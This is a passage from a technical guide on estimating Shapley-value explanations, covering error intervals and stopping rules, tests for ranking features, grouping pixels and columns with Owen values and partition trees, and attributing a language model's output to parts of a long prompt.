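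Across 13 datasets and image classes, 95% intervals computed from 100 coalitions contained the estimate from 10,000 coalitions between 87.9% and 98.4% of the time. Four of the 13 were below 90%. The worst was a dataset on criminal reoffending, where the intervals missed about 12% of the time instead of 5%. The predicted number of coalitions needed for a given level of certainty was accurate on images of handwritten fours. At the higher levels of certainty, this number varied from 200 to 20,000 between images, so using the same number of coalitions for every input gives some explanations much larger errors than others.

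The gap between v and a linear function comes from interactions and is the same each time one evaluates a given coalition, so it is not really noise. In the running game, the regression gives the exact values once it has all six intermediate coalitions. Its squared errors still sum to 87, so BayesSHAP would return a wide interval around a correct answer. The bootstrap has the same problem, because its resamples leave out some of the six coalitions. Both methods overstate the error when the sample covers most of the coalitions.

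One can test any of these intervals on games with known Shapley values. The Python package *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) includes exact values for 2,042 benchmark configurations. One can run the estimator many times on a benchmark game similar to the one being studied and count how often the 95% interval contains the exact value.

### Deciding when to stop

Covert and Lee propose to stop sampling when the largest standard error is a small fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest estimated values:

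$$\max_i \mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_i) < t\,\big(\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i\big)$$

They suggest t = 0.01. A relative limit is convenient because it has the same meaning for probabilities, log-odds and house prices. If σᵢ² is now the variance of player i's estimate multiplied by the number of samples so far, the total number required is approximately

$$\hat N = \frac{1}{t^2}\left(\frac{\max_i \sigma_i}{\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i}\right)^2$$

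The same rule works for permutation sampling. In the running game the values range from 1 to 8, so t = 0.01 allows a standard error of 0.07. Reaching that error takes about 3,470 independent orderings, or 103 pairs of an ordering and its reverse.

Covert and Lee compared the forecast with the number of samples that runs needed, for explanations of single predictions and for two measures of a feature's importance across a whole dataset. The forecasts were too high at first and became more accurate as samples accumulated. An early forecast is therefore good enough to tell whether a job will take minutes or days, but it is worth updating during the run.

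The rule has two weaknesses. If all the values are nearly equal, the gap on the right is close to zero and sampling continues almost indefinitely. If one feature dominates, the gap is so large that sampling can stop while the order of the other features is still uncertain. With t = 0.1, sampling in the running game would stop after about 35 orderings, which is too few to rank players 1 and 2.

### Testing whether one player is ahead of another

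Players 1 and 2 have values of 8 and 6. To test whether the difference of 2 is real, subtract player 2's contribution from player 1's in every ordering. The six orderings give differences of −4, −7, 8, 11, −7 and 11, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 66. The 95% interval for the mean difference excludes zero when its half-width is below 2, which requires

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{2}\right)^2 \times 66 \approx 64$$

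orderings. Adding the two players' own variances gives 17 + 17 = 34 instead of 66, and suggests that 33 orderings are enough. The calculation leaves out the covariance of −16. When player 1 joins after player 2 it gets the 6 that they produce together, and player 2 does not, so an ordering that overestimates one usually underestimates the other. With 33 orderings, there is still a chance of about 8% that player 2 comes out ahead.

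Some negative covariance is unavoidable when players share orderings, because the errors within a pass sum to zero. If all variances are equal, the average correlation is −1/(d − 1), which is only −0.05 for 20 players. But two features that interact strongly can have a correlation near −1, so it is safer to record their differences directly. If only separate intervals are available, checking that they do not overlap is sufficient to rank the two features, whatever the covariance. Here that takes 66 orderings, hardly more than the direct test.

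Even 64 orderings may be too few to detect the difference. At that sample size, the interval's half-width equals the true difference, so the interval will include zero in about half of all runs. An 80% chance of excluding zero requires 130 orderings.

Pairing each ordering with its reverse helps a great deal in this game. The differences within the three possible pairs average 3.5, 2 and 0.5, with a variance of 1.5, so the same formula gives a sample size of two pairs. The normal approximation is unreliable for such a small sample. Two random pairs are identical a third of the time, which makes the estimated standard error zero, and with two measurements the correct factor is 12.7 rather than 1.96. Twenty pairs would be a more sensible minimum. They use 40 orderings, still fewer than the 64 independent ones, and give an interval of about ±0.57 around the difference.

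Charts often rank features by absolute value. If two values have opposite signs, the difference between their sizes is the sum of the signed values, so the comparison requires adding the contributions instead of subtracting them. Negative covariance between the contributions then makes the comparison more precise. This method works only if both signs are certain.

### Verifying the top of the ranking

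Twenty features form 190 pairs, so if we test them all at the 5% level, some differences will probably look significant by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* tests each pair at 5%/190, which raises the factor from 1.96 to about 3.65 and increases the required sample about 3.5-fold. *Holm's method* is slightly less strict because it relaxes the threshold after each significant result.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, avoid most of this problem when the claim concerns only the highest ranks. To verify that the first-ranked feature is first, they compare it with every other feature and require every test to be significant at level α. If another feature actually has a higher value, they make a false claim only if the test against that feature is wrong, which happens with probability at most α. The threshold therefore doesn't need to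 be stricter when there are more features.

The feature that ranks first in a sample may do so by chance. Goldwasser and Hooker correct for this by calculating each p-value conditional on that feature having ranked first. When the runner-up is the closest competitor, the result is the same as that of an ordinary two-sided test between the top two features.

If the first rank passes, the procedure tests the second-ranked feature against all those below it, and continues until a test fails. The ranks verified by then are all correct with probability at least 1 − α. A variant verifies only the set of top K features, not their order. By the same calculation, 64 orderings would be enough to verify the whole ranking in the running game, because players 2 and 3 are much easier to separate than players 1 and 2. A Bonferroni correction for three pairs would raise this to 95.

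The method was tested on neural networks for five tabular datasets with 12 to 30 features, with two estimators each run 50 times on each of 30 inputs. In all 60 combinations of dataset, estimator, procedure and error limit, the error rate stayed within the limit for every input. But the rankings were often unreliable. On more than a quarter of the inputs from a German credit dataset, the method failed to verify even the first-ranked feature at the 5% level.

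The theory assumes that the features' estimates are independent, which holds if each feature has its own samples. KernelSHAP's estimates share samples, but the procedures were still valid in the experiments. For full passes through an ordering, however, assuming independence can underestimate the variance of a difference by almost half, as in the running game. The variance of the recorded differences should therefore replace the sum of the two estimates' variances.

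### Sampling until the ranking is certain

Checking the ranking after every batch of samples and stopping as soon as it is significant raises the error rate, because every check is another chance of a false positive. Five equally spaced checks at the 5% level have a combined error rate of about 14%. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two ways to avoid this.

SPRT-SHAP applies Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test to KernelSHAP. It compares how likely the data are if the order is right with how likely they are if it is wrong, and stops only when the ratio is large. The test can be checked at any time, but this requires stronger evidence. With an error limit of 10%, it failed to verify the order of the top five features on all five datasets within the budget, although it verified the set of five each time.

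StableSHAP samples each feature separately. When a test between features i and j fails, it discards the samples for both and draws a new set of size

$$n' = \left(\frac{1.96}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

for each of them, here with α = 0.05. For players 1 and 2 the formula gives 33 contributions each. That is the correct number here because separately sampled players have no covariance. At two evaluations per contribution, the comparison takes 132 evaluations, compared with 256 for 64 full passes. StableSHAP also saves samples on clear cases. In one census-income example the top feature, marital status, was so far ahead that the method never went beyond its first 100 samples.

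StableSHAP verified both the order and the set of the top five features on all five datasets. Its highest error rates reached the limits of 10% and 20% in several settings. Fresh samples make successive tests independent, but repeated testing still raises the chance of a false positive. Three independent tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of producing at least one. It would be prudent to limit the number of tests and divide α among them.

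Other researchers treat the search for the top k features as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payoffs. Kolpaczki and colleagues made this connection for Shapley values in 2021. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) describes each player as a machine and each random marginal contribution as a payoff. The aim is to find the k machines with the highest average payoffs, without having to measure the others precisely. Goldwasser and Hooker point out that the guarantees of Kolpaczki and colleagues depend on the gaps between the true values, which are not known in advance.

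Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP@k*, apply the idea to refused loans, where US lenders have to give the applicant the main reasons. Their method looks for the k features with the highest values, but accepts any feature within ε of the k-th highest. It works as follows:

1. Take an initial sample for every feature and compute an interval for each at error probability δ/d.
2. Split the features into the k with the highest estimates and the rest.
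3. Find the lowest lower limit in the top group and the highest upper limit in the rest.
4. Stop if the upper limit exceeds the lower one by at most ε. Otherwise, sample the two features that these limits belong to and return to step 2.

KernelSHAP can't sample features individually, so its version uses only the stopping rule. The baseline for comparison keeps sampling until every feature's interval is narrower than ε. For the top four features with ε = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the average numbers of model evaluations were:

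| Dataset | Features | Separate sampling, all intervals narrow | Separate sampling, SHAP@k | KernelSHAP, all intervals narrow | KernelSHAP, SHAP@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 61 | 397,607 | 27,982 | 221,114 | 27,632 |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 23 | 95,641 | 9,221 | 59,230 | 12,986 |
| UCI Credit Approval | 15 | 53,460 | 14,485 | 34,336 | 7,275 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 10,501 | 3,184 | 6,883 | 5,593 |

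The savings are largest when there are many features. The 11 features in the last row have only 2,048 coalitions, so computing the exact values takes fewer evaluations than any method in the table. With 15 features, the exact calculation takes 32,768 evaluations, which is fewer than either baseline needs.

The error probability of one in a million is also unusually strict. With 61 features, allowing 5% would need about a third as many samples. However, Kariyappa and colleagues divide δ among the features but not among the repeated checks, so the actual error probability may be higher than δ. Their method returns an unordered set. They suggest running it for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on to get the order, but did not test this.

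### What the intervals leave out

All of these intervals describe the error from sampling orderings or coalitions, not the variation from the choice of background rows. For a linear model, one pass gives exact values for the chosen background rows, so an interval computed from orderings has zero width, even though another set of background rows would give different values.

Chen and colleagues note that marginal Shapley values are averages of single-baseline values, one for each background row. If a player's single-baseline values have a standard deviation of τᵢ across rows, using |B| random rows instead of the whole population adds a standard error of τᵢ/√|B|, which more orderings don't reduce. In a linear model, a feature one standard deviation from its mean has a Shapley value of magnitude τᵢ, so the standard error is 32% of that magnitude with 10 background rows, 10% with 100 and 3% with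 1,000.

For other models, one can estimate τᵢ from model calls the estimator already makes, by keeping a separate running average of each player's contributions for each background row and measuring the scatter between rows. Alternatively, one can draw a new random row with every ordering, so that the standard error across passes includes both sources of error. Accounting for both matters most for rankings as unstable as the one for the refused loan described by Hwang and colleagues.

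The intervals also treat the trained model as fixed. If a bank retrains its credit model with a different random seed, the Shapley values may change even though the predictions are almost as accurate. Sarpong and Commey list possible ways to carry training uncertainty into an explanation, such as measuring disagreement within an ensemble of models, but consider the question still open. The direct method is to retrain the model several times and report how much the Shapley values vary. But for an applicant refused by one particular model, the relevant values are the ones for that model.

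Bias is the most misleading error that an interval can omit, because a larger sample narrows the interval without moving it closer to the exact value. An ordinary least-squares fit with pair terms converges to 7.75 for player 1 instead of 8, so with enough samples its bootstrap interval will exclude the correct answer. Truncation can be worse, since stopping within 3 of the full value gives player 3 an interval of 0 ± 0, although its value is 1. The only way to detect such errors is to compare the results with those of an unbiased estimator on a few inputs.

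### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. They present it as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. Seven of the items are closely connected to estimation:

- The model and the exact output being explained, such as a probability or log-odds.
- What counts as a feature, and whether the chart shows signed, absolute or normalised values.
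- The baseline or background distribution, with the number of rows.
- The value function, for example marginal or conditional.
- The sampling design and the budget.
- Which properties the estimates satisfy, such as efficiency.
- The number of samples, random seeds, variance estimates and signs of convergence.

The other three items are a sanity check that the explanation depends on what the model has learned, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known failure modes that apply.

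A report on a credit model with 20 features could describe the estimation like this: "We explain the probability of default with marginal Shapley values, using 100 random training rows as background. We used 250 pairs of orderings, which took 10,500 evaluations, or 1.05 million model calls. The largest standard error, computed from the pairs, was 0.004, and the values ranged over 0.12. The first two ranks passed a test at the 5% level, but the third and fourth features were too close to separate." The report should also include the seed and specify whether the standard errors account for the choice of background rows.

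That last point is easy to miss. One of the checklist's own examples describes exact TreeSHAP values computed with 1,000 reference rows from the training data as having no sampling error, which is correct only if those rows, rather than the full training distribution, define the target.

The same information helps when two explanation methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking first that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring each method's error against a run with a larger budget. A disagreement reflects a real difference between the methods only if it remains after these checks.

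Software can make error estimates easy to skip. Error bounds are off by default in SHAP's older permutation interface, and the introductory example for shapiq estimates interactions with a budget of 1,024 evaluations and plots them as a network without requesting an error estimate. If a package returns only point estimates, users can split the budget into ten runs, each with its own seed and its own random background rows. The average of the ten runs is the estimate, and their standard deviation divided by √10 is a standard error that reflects random variation in both the sampled coalitions and the background rows.

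## Grouping pixels, words and columns before estimating

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If every number is a player, one pass of permutation sampling takes 150,529 evaluations. At the speed Mitchell and colleagues measured for their image classifier, 100 passes would take about six and a half hours, and most of the resulting error bars would probably include zero. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) points out that removing single pixels is unlikely to change a prediction meaningfully.

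The usual remedy is to treat a group of inputs as one player, so that its members appear and disappear together:

| Players | Number of players | Evaluations for one pass | Evaluations for exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single numbers | 150,528 | 150,529 | 2 to the power 150,528 |
| Tiles of 14 by 14 pixels | 256 | 257 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |
| Tiles of 56 by 56 pixels | 16 | 17 | 65,536 |

Exact values for the 16 large tiles take less than two minutes at the same speed. Grouping the columns of a table saves just as much. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) gives the example of putting 50 features into five groups, which reduces the number of coalitions from 2⁵⁰ to 32, a factor of more than 10¹³.

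### What grouping does to the target

Merging players 2 and 3 of the running game leaves two players. The group contributes 2 if it joins first and 15 − 4 = 11 if it joins after player 1, so its Shapley value is the average, 6.5. The separate values of players 2 and 3 are 6 and 1, which sum to 7. More computation can't remove this difference of 0.5, because both figures are exact and come from different games.

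The gap comes from how the three-way effect of 3 is split. Three separate players get 1 each, so players 2 and 3 together get 2. After those two are merged, only two players share the effect, and each gets 1.5.

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Take an all-or-nothing effect of size a among the players in a set T, and suppose that g different groups have members in T. For one of these groups, G, the effect adds

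$$\frac{a}{g}\ \text{ to the group's own value}, \qquad a\,\frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}\ \text{ to the sum of its members' values}$$

The two are equal if every group involved supplies the same number of players to T. This always holds for effects inside one group and for effects between two players. A gap therefore requires an interaction among at least three players that reaches across groups and involves them unequally. (Even then, the gaps from several effects can cancel.)

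Jullum and colleagues prove a narrower result, that the two values agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. In their simulations with ten features, the gap grew with the correlation between features, even for a linear model, because they use the conditional value function, which makes correlated features interact. With the marginal value function, a linear model has no interactions, so the gap is zero for any grouping. They also report a large gap for independent features with only pairwise interactions, although the exact gap is zero by the condition above. This may be due to errors in the conditional averages, each computed from 1,000 random draws.

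They see no reason to prefer the sum, which takes longer to compute and isn't a Shapley value of the grouped game. The sum also depends on how many columns a group has. If the bank stored savings in two columns and the three-way effect needed both, players 2 and 3 would have three of the four columns involved, and their sum would include 2.25 of the 3. The group's own value would still include 1.5.

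But a group's value depends on how many groups there are. Splitting {2, 3} back into single players raises their total from 6.5 to 7. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) analyses such splits for groups of training data, where an owner who is paid by value could gain by splitting their group.

### Where to draw the boundaries

Fixed tiles need no preprocessing and are the same for every image, so one can average the results at each position across images. But they cut through objects. A dog's head located where four tiles meet gets four moderate values instead of one large one.

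*Superpixels* are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The common algorithm SLIC runs k-means clustering on five numbers per pixel, three for its colour and two for its position. In a typical recent use, *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) set SLIC to produce 250 regions per image and estimated their values from 5,000 samples. Superpixels follow visible edges but differ in size, which can make charts misleading because a large region looks more important than a small one with the same value.

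Segmentation masks outline whole objects. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) detects objects with a network called GroundingDINO and outlines them with SAM (Segment Anything Model), so each player has a name such as "dog". In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) point out that SAM's masks overlap and don't cover the whole image. Painting the masks from largest to smallest resolves the overlaps and keeps small objects on top. The leftover background should also be a player, because otherwise it stays visible in every coalition and the values leave out its effect.

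Language models read text as tokens, which are often fragments of words. Hiding half a word tends to produce nonsense, so words are the smallest sensible players. Using sentences as players takes fewer evaluations (exact values for a 300-word passage with 15 sentences take 32,768), but a sentence's value doesn't show which word mattered. Long prompts may need several levels of grouping, such as documents, paragraphs and sentences.

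For tables, Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping columns by meaning or by correlation. They divided the features of a car-insurance model into personal information, track record and car information, which leaves only eight coalitions. For a driver with ten penalty points and a recently revoked licence, the track record clearly raised the predicted risk of a claim. They say there is no gold standard for grouping and that trying several groupings can be informative.

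Some columns should always stay together. If ten 0-or-1 columns encode an applicant's job, hiding them separately creates applicants with two jobs or none.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) goes further and groups all inputs that interact. Each group's Shapley value is then its effect when present alone, so no averaging is needed. This works well when a model is a sum of small, separate parts. In the running game, all three players interact, so they would form a single group with a value of 15, which doesn't show how much each player contributes.

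### How much the boundaries matter

Most experiments on this question use LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME hides random regions of an image and fits a linear function to the model's outputs, much as KernelSHAP does but with different weights. Its coefficients differ from Shapley values but depend in a similar way on how the image is divided into regions.

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues found in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) that the image parts LIME selected varied strongly between four superpixel algorithms. The parts selected with Quickshift, LIME's default, agreed least with the areas people had marked as relevant. In *AttributionLab* (2023), LIME passed both versions of a faithfulness test when it used SAM's masks, but failed at least one version with each of two older segmentation algorithms.

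*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) compared five attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME, on three image classifiers while varying the regions and the sampling scheme. The regions and the sampling scheme significantly affected performance, while the choice of method had little effect. If a study runs SHAP and LIME with their default regions, differences between their results may therefore come from the regions rather than the methods.

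The most detailed results are for scanned documents. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) compares superpixels, grids and text boxes found by optical character recognition (OCR) for explaining a classifier's predictions on invoices, budgets and forms. The table shows how well repeated runs agreed on the ranking of the regions, where 1 is perfect agreement. The insertion score measures how quickly the prediction recovers as regions are added, starting with the most important. The deletion score measures how slowly it falls as they are removed in the same order.

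| Regions | Agreement between runs | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| OCR text boxes | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and a 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Much of the difference in agreement comes from the number of regions. A regression with 16 coefficients is less noisy than one with hundreds, wherever the boundaries are, so good agreement doesn't show that the regions suit the question. Quickshift also ranks above the 4 by 4 grid on deletion scores but below it on insertion scores.

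Many pages in this dataset carry printed identification codes that reveal the document's class, and classifiers learn to rely on them. In a check on 60 of the documents, the code was the most important region in 15 when the regions were text boxes. With SLIC, it was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. An auditor using SLIC would probably have missed the classifier's reliance on the code. The comparison somewhat favours the text boxes, because Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 documents by the text-box result and don't report how often SLIC alone ranked a code first.

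### Owen values: keeping the members of a group together

A group's value doesn't show how much each member contributed. Guillermo Owen's 1977 extension of the Shapley value divides the group's value among its members. The *Owen value* is a player's average marginal contribution over only the orderings in which each group's members join consecutively.

With the groups {1} and {2, 3}, this rules out the orderings 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2, where player 1 comes between the other two. Averaging over the remaining four orderings gives players 1, 2 and 3 values of 8.5, 5.75 and 0.75, compared with Shapley values of 8, 6 and 1. The values of players 2 and 3 now sum to 6.5, the value of their group. In every game, the values of a group's members sum to the group's value in this way.

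With grouped features, permutation sampling shuffles the groups, then shuffles the members inside each group, and runs the pass as before. This gives an unbiased estimate of the Owen value, with the usual standard error. Reversing such an ordering also keeps the groups together, so each ordering can still be paired with its reverse.

The reverse of a permitted ordering is also permitted, so each player in a pair comes after the other in half of the permitted orderings. The Owen value therefore splits an interaction between two players equally, as the Shapley value does. The two values can differ only if three or more players interact.

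Exact computation also becomes faster, because at most one group can be partly present at any time. Sixteen features in four groups of four have 65,536 coalitions, but only 464 occur in a permitted ordering. Of these, 16 contain only whole groups and 448 contain one partial group (4 groups × 14 partial subsets × 8 combinations of the other groups).

### SHAP's partition explainer

The partition explainer in the SHAP package repeats this idea at every level of a tree. For an image, the usual tree splits the image in half along its longer side, then each half the same way, down to single pixels. For a table, SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* builds the tree by clustering the columns.

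Suppose a region T splits into T₁ and T₂ while a set Q of other regions is present. The algorithm already has v(Q) and v(Q ∪ T), so it needs two new evaluations, v(Q ∪ T₁) and v(Q ∪ T₂). Treating the halves as two players, it credits T₁ with

$$\tfrac12\big[v(Q \cup T_1) - v(Q)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(Q \cup T) - v(Q \cup T_2)\big]$$

and T₂ with the rest. To split T₁ in turn, it has to consider two situations, one with T₂ hidden and one with T₂ present, and the same applies to T₂. The number of splits therefore quadruples from one level to the next. A balanced tree with d players at the bottom takes

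$$2 + 8 + 32 + \dots = \tfrac23\,(d^2 - 1)$$

evaluations, plus one each for the empty and full coalitions. That agrees with the quadratic running time in SHAP's documentation. It comes to 43,692 evaluations for 256 tiles, but about 1.7 billion for the 50,176 pixels of the image above.

In practice the user sets a budget, and the algorithm stops when the budget runs out. According to Rashid and colleagues, it always splits the region with the largest value next, and at the end it divides each unsplit region's value evenly among its pixels. If it stops after the first split in the running game, players 2 and 3 each get half of 6.5, or 3.25, instead of 5.75 and 0.75, but the total is still correct.

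SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook recommends the partition explainer for text and images, where sharing credit within a contiguous chunk makes sense, and the permutation explainer for tables. The permutation explainer can use the same clustering tree without leaving credit assigned to whole clusters.

Choosing regions by value can also miss effects that cancel out. If one half of a region raises the prediction by 5 and the other half lowers it by 5, the region's value is zero, and the algorithm may never evaluate the halves separately.

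The partition explainer draws no random coalitions, so repeated runs agree and there is no standard error to report. Its results still depend on the tree. The running game allows three:

| First split | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} and {2, 3} | 8.5 | 5.75 | 0.75 |
| {2} and {1, 3} | 7.75 | 6.5 | 0.75 |
| {3} and {1, 2} | 7.75 | 5.75 | 1.5 |
| **Shapley value** | **8** | **6** | **1** |

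Player 3's value is twice as large under one tree as under another, although every row is exact for its own tree. The unpaired player gets half of the three-way effect, and the other two get a quarter each. A report that uses the partition explainer should specify the tree along with the budget.

SHAP's documentation calls the results Owen values. In a GitHub proposal, a contributor argues that values computed over a nested hierarchy are correctly called Winter values, since Owen's original definition has only one level of groups.

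### h-Shap: opening only the regions that matter

Some classifiers detect a single kind of object, such as an infected cell in a blood smear. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021) present h-Shap, a method for explaining such classifiers. They assume that the output is 1 if at least one visible part of the image contains the object, and 0 otherwise. A region with a value of zero then contains nothing relevant, so h-Shap need not divide it further.

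The method works as follows:

1. Divide the image into four quadrants and compute their exact Shapley values, which takes 16 evaluations.
2. Discard every quadrant whose value is not above a threshold.
3. Divide each remaining quadrant into four and repeat, with everything outside that quadrant hidden.
4. Stop at a chosen minimum size, and give all the regions that remain equal values that sum to 1.

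If any one of k regions is enough for a positive result, the regions are interchangeable, so each has the same Shapley value, 1/k.

With n regions at the lowest level, of which k are relevant, the method takes at most

$$16\,k\,\log_4 n$$

evaluations. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains 1,024 squares of 32 by 32 pixels, so finding a single relevant square takes at most 16 × 5 = 80 evaluations. One pass of permutation sampling over the same squares takes 1,025, and the full partition tree takes about 700,000.

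Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on synthetic images containing crosses, blood smears with malaria parasites, and street scenes with green traffic lights. h-Shap was 10 to 100 times faster than the other Shapley-based methods, and its maps matched the labelled objects more closely. Only Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activations, was faster, but its maps were less accurate.

These tasks suit the assumption well. The scoring rule also helped h-Shap, because the rule counted every pixel with a value above one millionth as part of the explanation. This lowers the accuracy of a method that spreads tiny amounts of credit over the background, even if nearly all of its credit is in the right place.

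Outside such tasks, h-Shap can discard regions that matter. Suppose it split the players in the running game into {1} and {2, 3}, then split {2, 3}. Player 1 is hidden, so player 3 adds nothing and is discarded, although its Shapley value is 1. The minimum size matters for the same reason. In the malaria images, the maps failed at patches of 5 by 5 pixels, which show too little of a cell for the network to recognise it. Teneggi and colleagues also note that an object may lie across quadrants, and suggest averaging the results over shifted grids.

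### Trees that follow the image

The partition explainer needs many cuts to isolate an object whose outline doesn't follow its straight lines. ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, keeps the algorithm but replaces the tree. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the lowest score

$$\text{(squared colour range)} \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

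computed for the merged region. Regions of uniform colour and compact shape form early, and the area term keeps the tree balanced. Colour matters most. In a test on 100 images with 100 evaluations each, leaving out the colour term reduced the best overlap with the labelled object by 24%, while leaving out the perimeter reduced it by 4%.

They compared the two kinds of tree on seven tasks, with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations. The image-adapted tree scored better overall, although the straight-line tree did slightly better on one of four measures for a ResNet50 classifier. Overlap with object outlines is a biased measure because a tree built from visible edges tends to produce object-shaped maps whether or not the model relies on the object.

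One of the seven tasks avoids this problem by using an artificial model whose output is the visible fraction of the object's pixels. The pixels don't interact in this model, so the exact Shapley values are the same for both trees, and the trees differ only in how quickly their estimates reach those values. The straight-line tree needed many more model evaluations to match the image-adapted one.

In a user study, 20 graduate students each ranked four explanation maps for four images. The image-adapted tree came first in 51% of the rankings, with an average rank of 1.79. Grad-CAM averaged 2.41, LIME 2.56 and the straight-line tree 3.24. The image-adapted tree's lead was clearly significant only over the straight-line tree. The students said they liked the crisp, clean look of the maps, which is a reason to use them in a presentation but not evidence that they are accurate.

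Grouping pixels by colour separates objects only roughly, and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) builds its tree from semantic regions instead. It compares this tree with straight-line and SLIC-based trees only through example heatmaps, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. SAM's masks aren't nested, so they need further processing before they can form such a tree.

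### A procedure for choosing groups

1. **Choose groups that could answer the question.** To find out whether a classifier relies on the dog or the grass, use object masks. To check for printed codes, use text boxes. If possible, keep to about 15 groups, so that exact values are affordable.
2. **Repeat the explanation with different boundaries.** Shift the grid by half a tile, or change the number of superpixels, and compare the total value over the same part of the image. Report only conclusions that survive the change.
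3. **Split a group only if its value exceeds its error.** If the 95% interval includes zero, the values of the parts will mostly be noise. When the group values are exact, use their variation between the groupings in step 2 as the error.
4. **Keep the parts together when estimating again.** With Owen orderings, the parts add up to the value of the group they came from. Draw new orderings, because the groups that passed step 3 may have done so partly by luck.
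5. **Split a few groups with low values as well**, in case their parts have large effects that cancel.

For the image with 16 tiles, 50 pairs of orderings take 1,700 evaluations. If three tiles pass the test in step 3 and a fourth serves as the check in step 5, splitting all four into quarters gives 28 players, and another 50 pairs take 2,900 evaluations. The total of 4,600 is less than a fifth of the 25,700 needed for 100 orderings of 256 tiles, though each quarter is four times as large as one of those 256 tiles.

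## Attributing a language model's output to a long prompt

Suppose a bank's language model reads 50 passages from a customer's file, 10,000 tokens in all, and recommends refusing a loan. To find out which passages led to the recommendation, the bank can treat each passage as a player, like the tiles of an image. But the model returns text instead of a number, so the bank has to decide what v measures. Each evaluation also runs a large model on thousands of tokens, so computing time quickly becomes the main constraint.

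### Turning a prompt into a game

The players can be anything from single tokens to whole documents. Only the text whose influence is being measured needs to be divided into players. The instructions and the question usually stay in the prompt for every coalition, because without them the model has no task.

To hide part of a prompt, *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes the tokens and joins up the rest, while *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaces each hidden word with a mask token. Deletion works well for whole passages because the remaining text still reads normally, but deleting a single word can change the meaning. Removing "not" from "the licence was not revoked", for example, leaves a fluent sentence that means the opposite. A mask token marks the gap, but many generative models were not trained with one. As with the baselines for tabular data, the method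 of hiding text determines which game is being analysed.

The usual choice for v is the log-probability of a fixed answer. If the model's answer to the full prompt consists of the tokens y₁, …, y_T, and x_S is the prompt with only coalition S present, then

$$v(S) = \log p(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x_S, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The answer is already known, so a single run of the model gives the probabilities of all its tokens without generating any text. Since v is a sum over those tokens, each Shapley value is also a sum over them. The same evaluations therefore give separate Shapley values for each word of the answer, so the bank can explain "refuse" separately from the rest of the sentence.

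Kang and colleagues divide the log-probability by the length of the answer, which only rescales the values. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability itself, which defines a different game. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.009 with neither of two passages, 0.09 with either one and 0.9 with both. On the log scale, each passage always adds 2.3, so the passages don't interact and one ordering gives the exact values. On the probability scale, the first passage added raises the value by 0.081 and the second by 0.81.

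However, the log scale gives a lot of weight to changes between tiny probabilities. Raising an answer's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ adds 13.8 to the log-probability, even though the model would almost never give that answer before or after the change. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.9 adds only 4.5.

Using a fixed answer also makes v depend on that answer's exact wording. If removing a passage makes the model write "decline" instead of "refuse", the log-probability of the original answer falls even though the recommendation is the same. Some commercial models also don't return the probability of a given text. The alternative is to let the model write a new answer for each coalition and measure how similar it is to the original. Horovicz and Goldshmidt use the cosine similarity of word counts, with more weight on rare words (TF-IDF). For closed models, Wang and colleagues use BLEU, a score based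 on shared word sequences. Both scores can stay high when the meaning is reversed. With plain word counts, "the licence was revoked" and "the licence was not revoked" have a cosine similarity of 0.89.

### Noise from generated answers

If the model picks its words at random, the same coalition gives a different answer each time. The natural target is then the average similarity over all possible answers, and each generated answer is a noisy measurement of it. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such measurements. If each has a noise variance of τ², and the noise is independent, the variance of a player's estimate after n orderings is

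$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + 2\tau^2}{n}$$

When τ is as large as σᵢ, the same accuracy takes three times as many orderings. Averaging several answers per coalition reduces only the second term, while using the same generations for new orderings reduces both.

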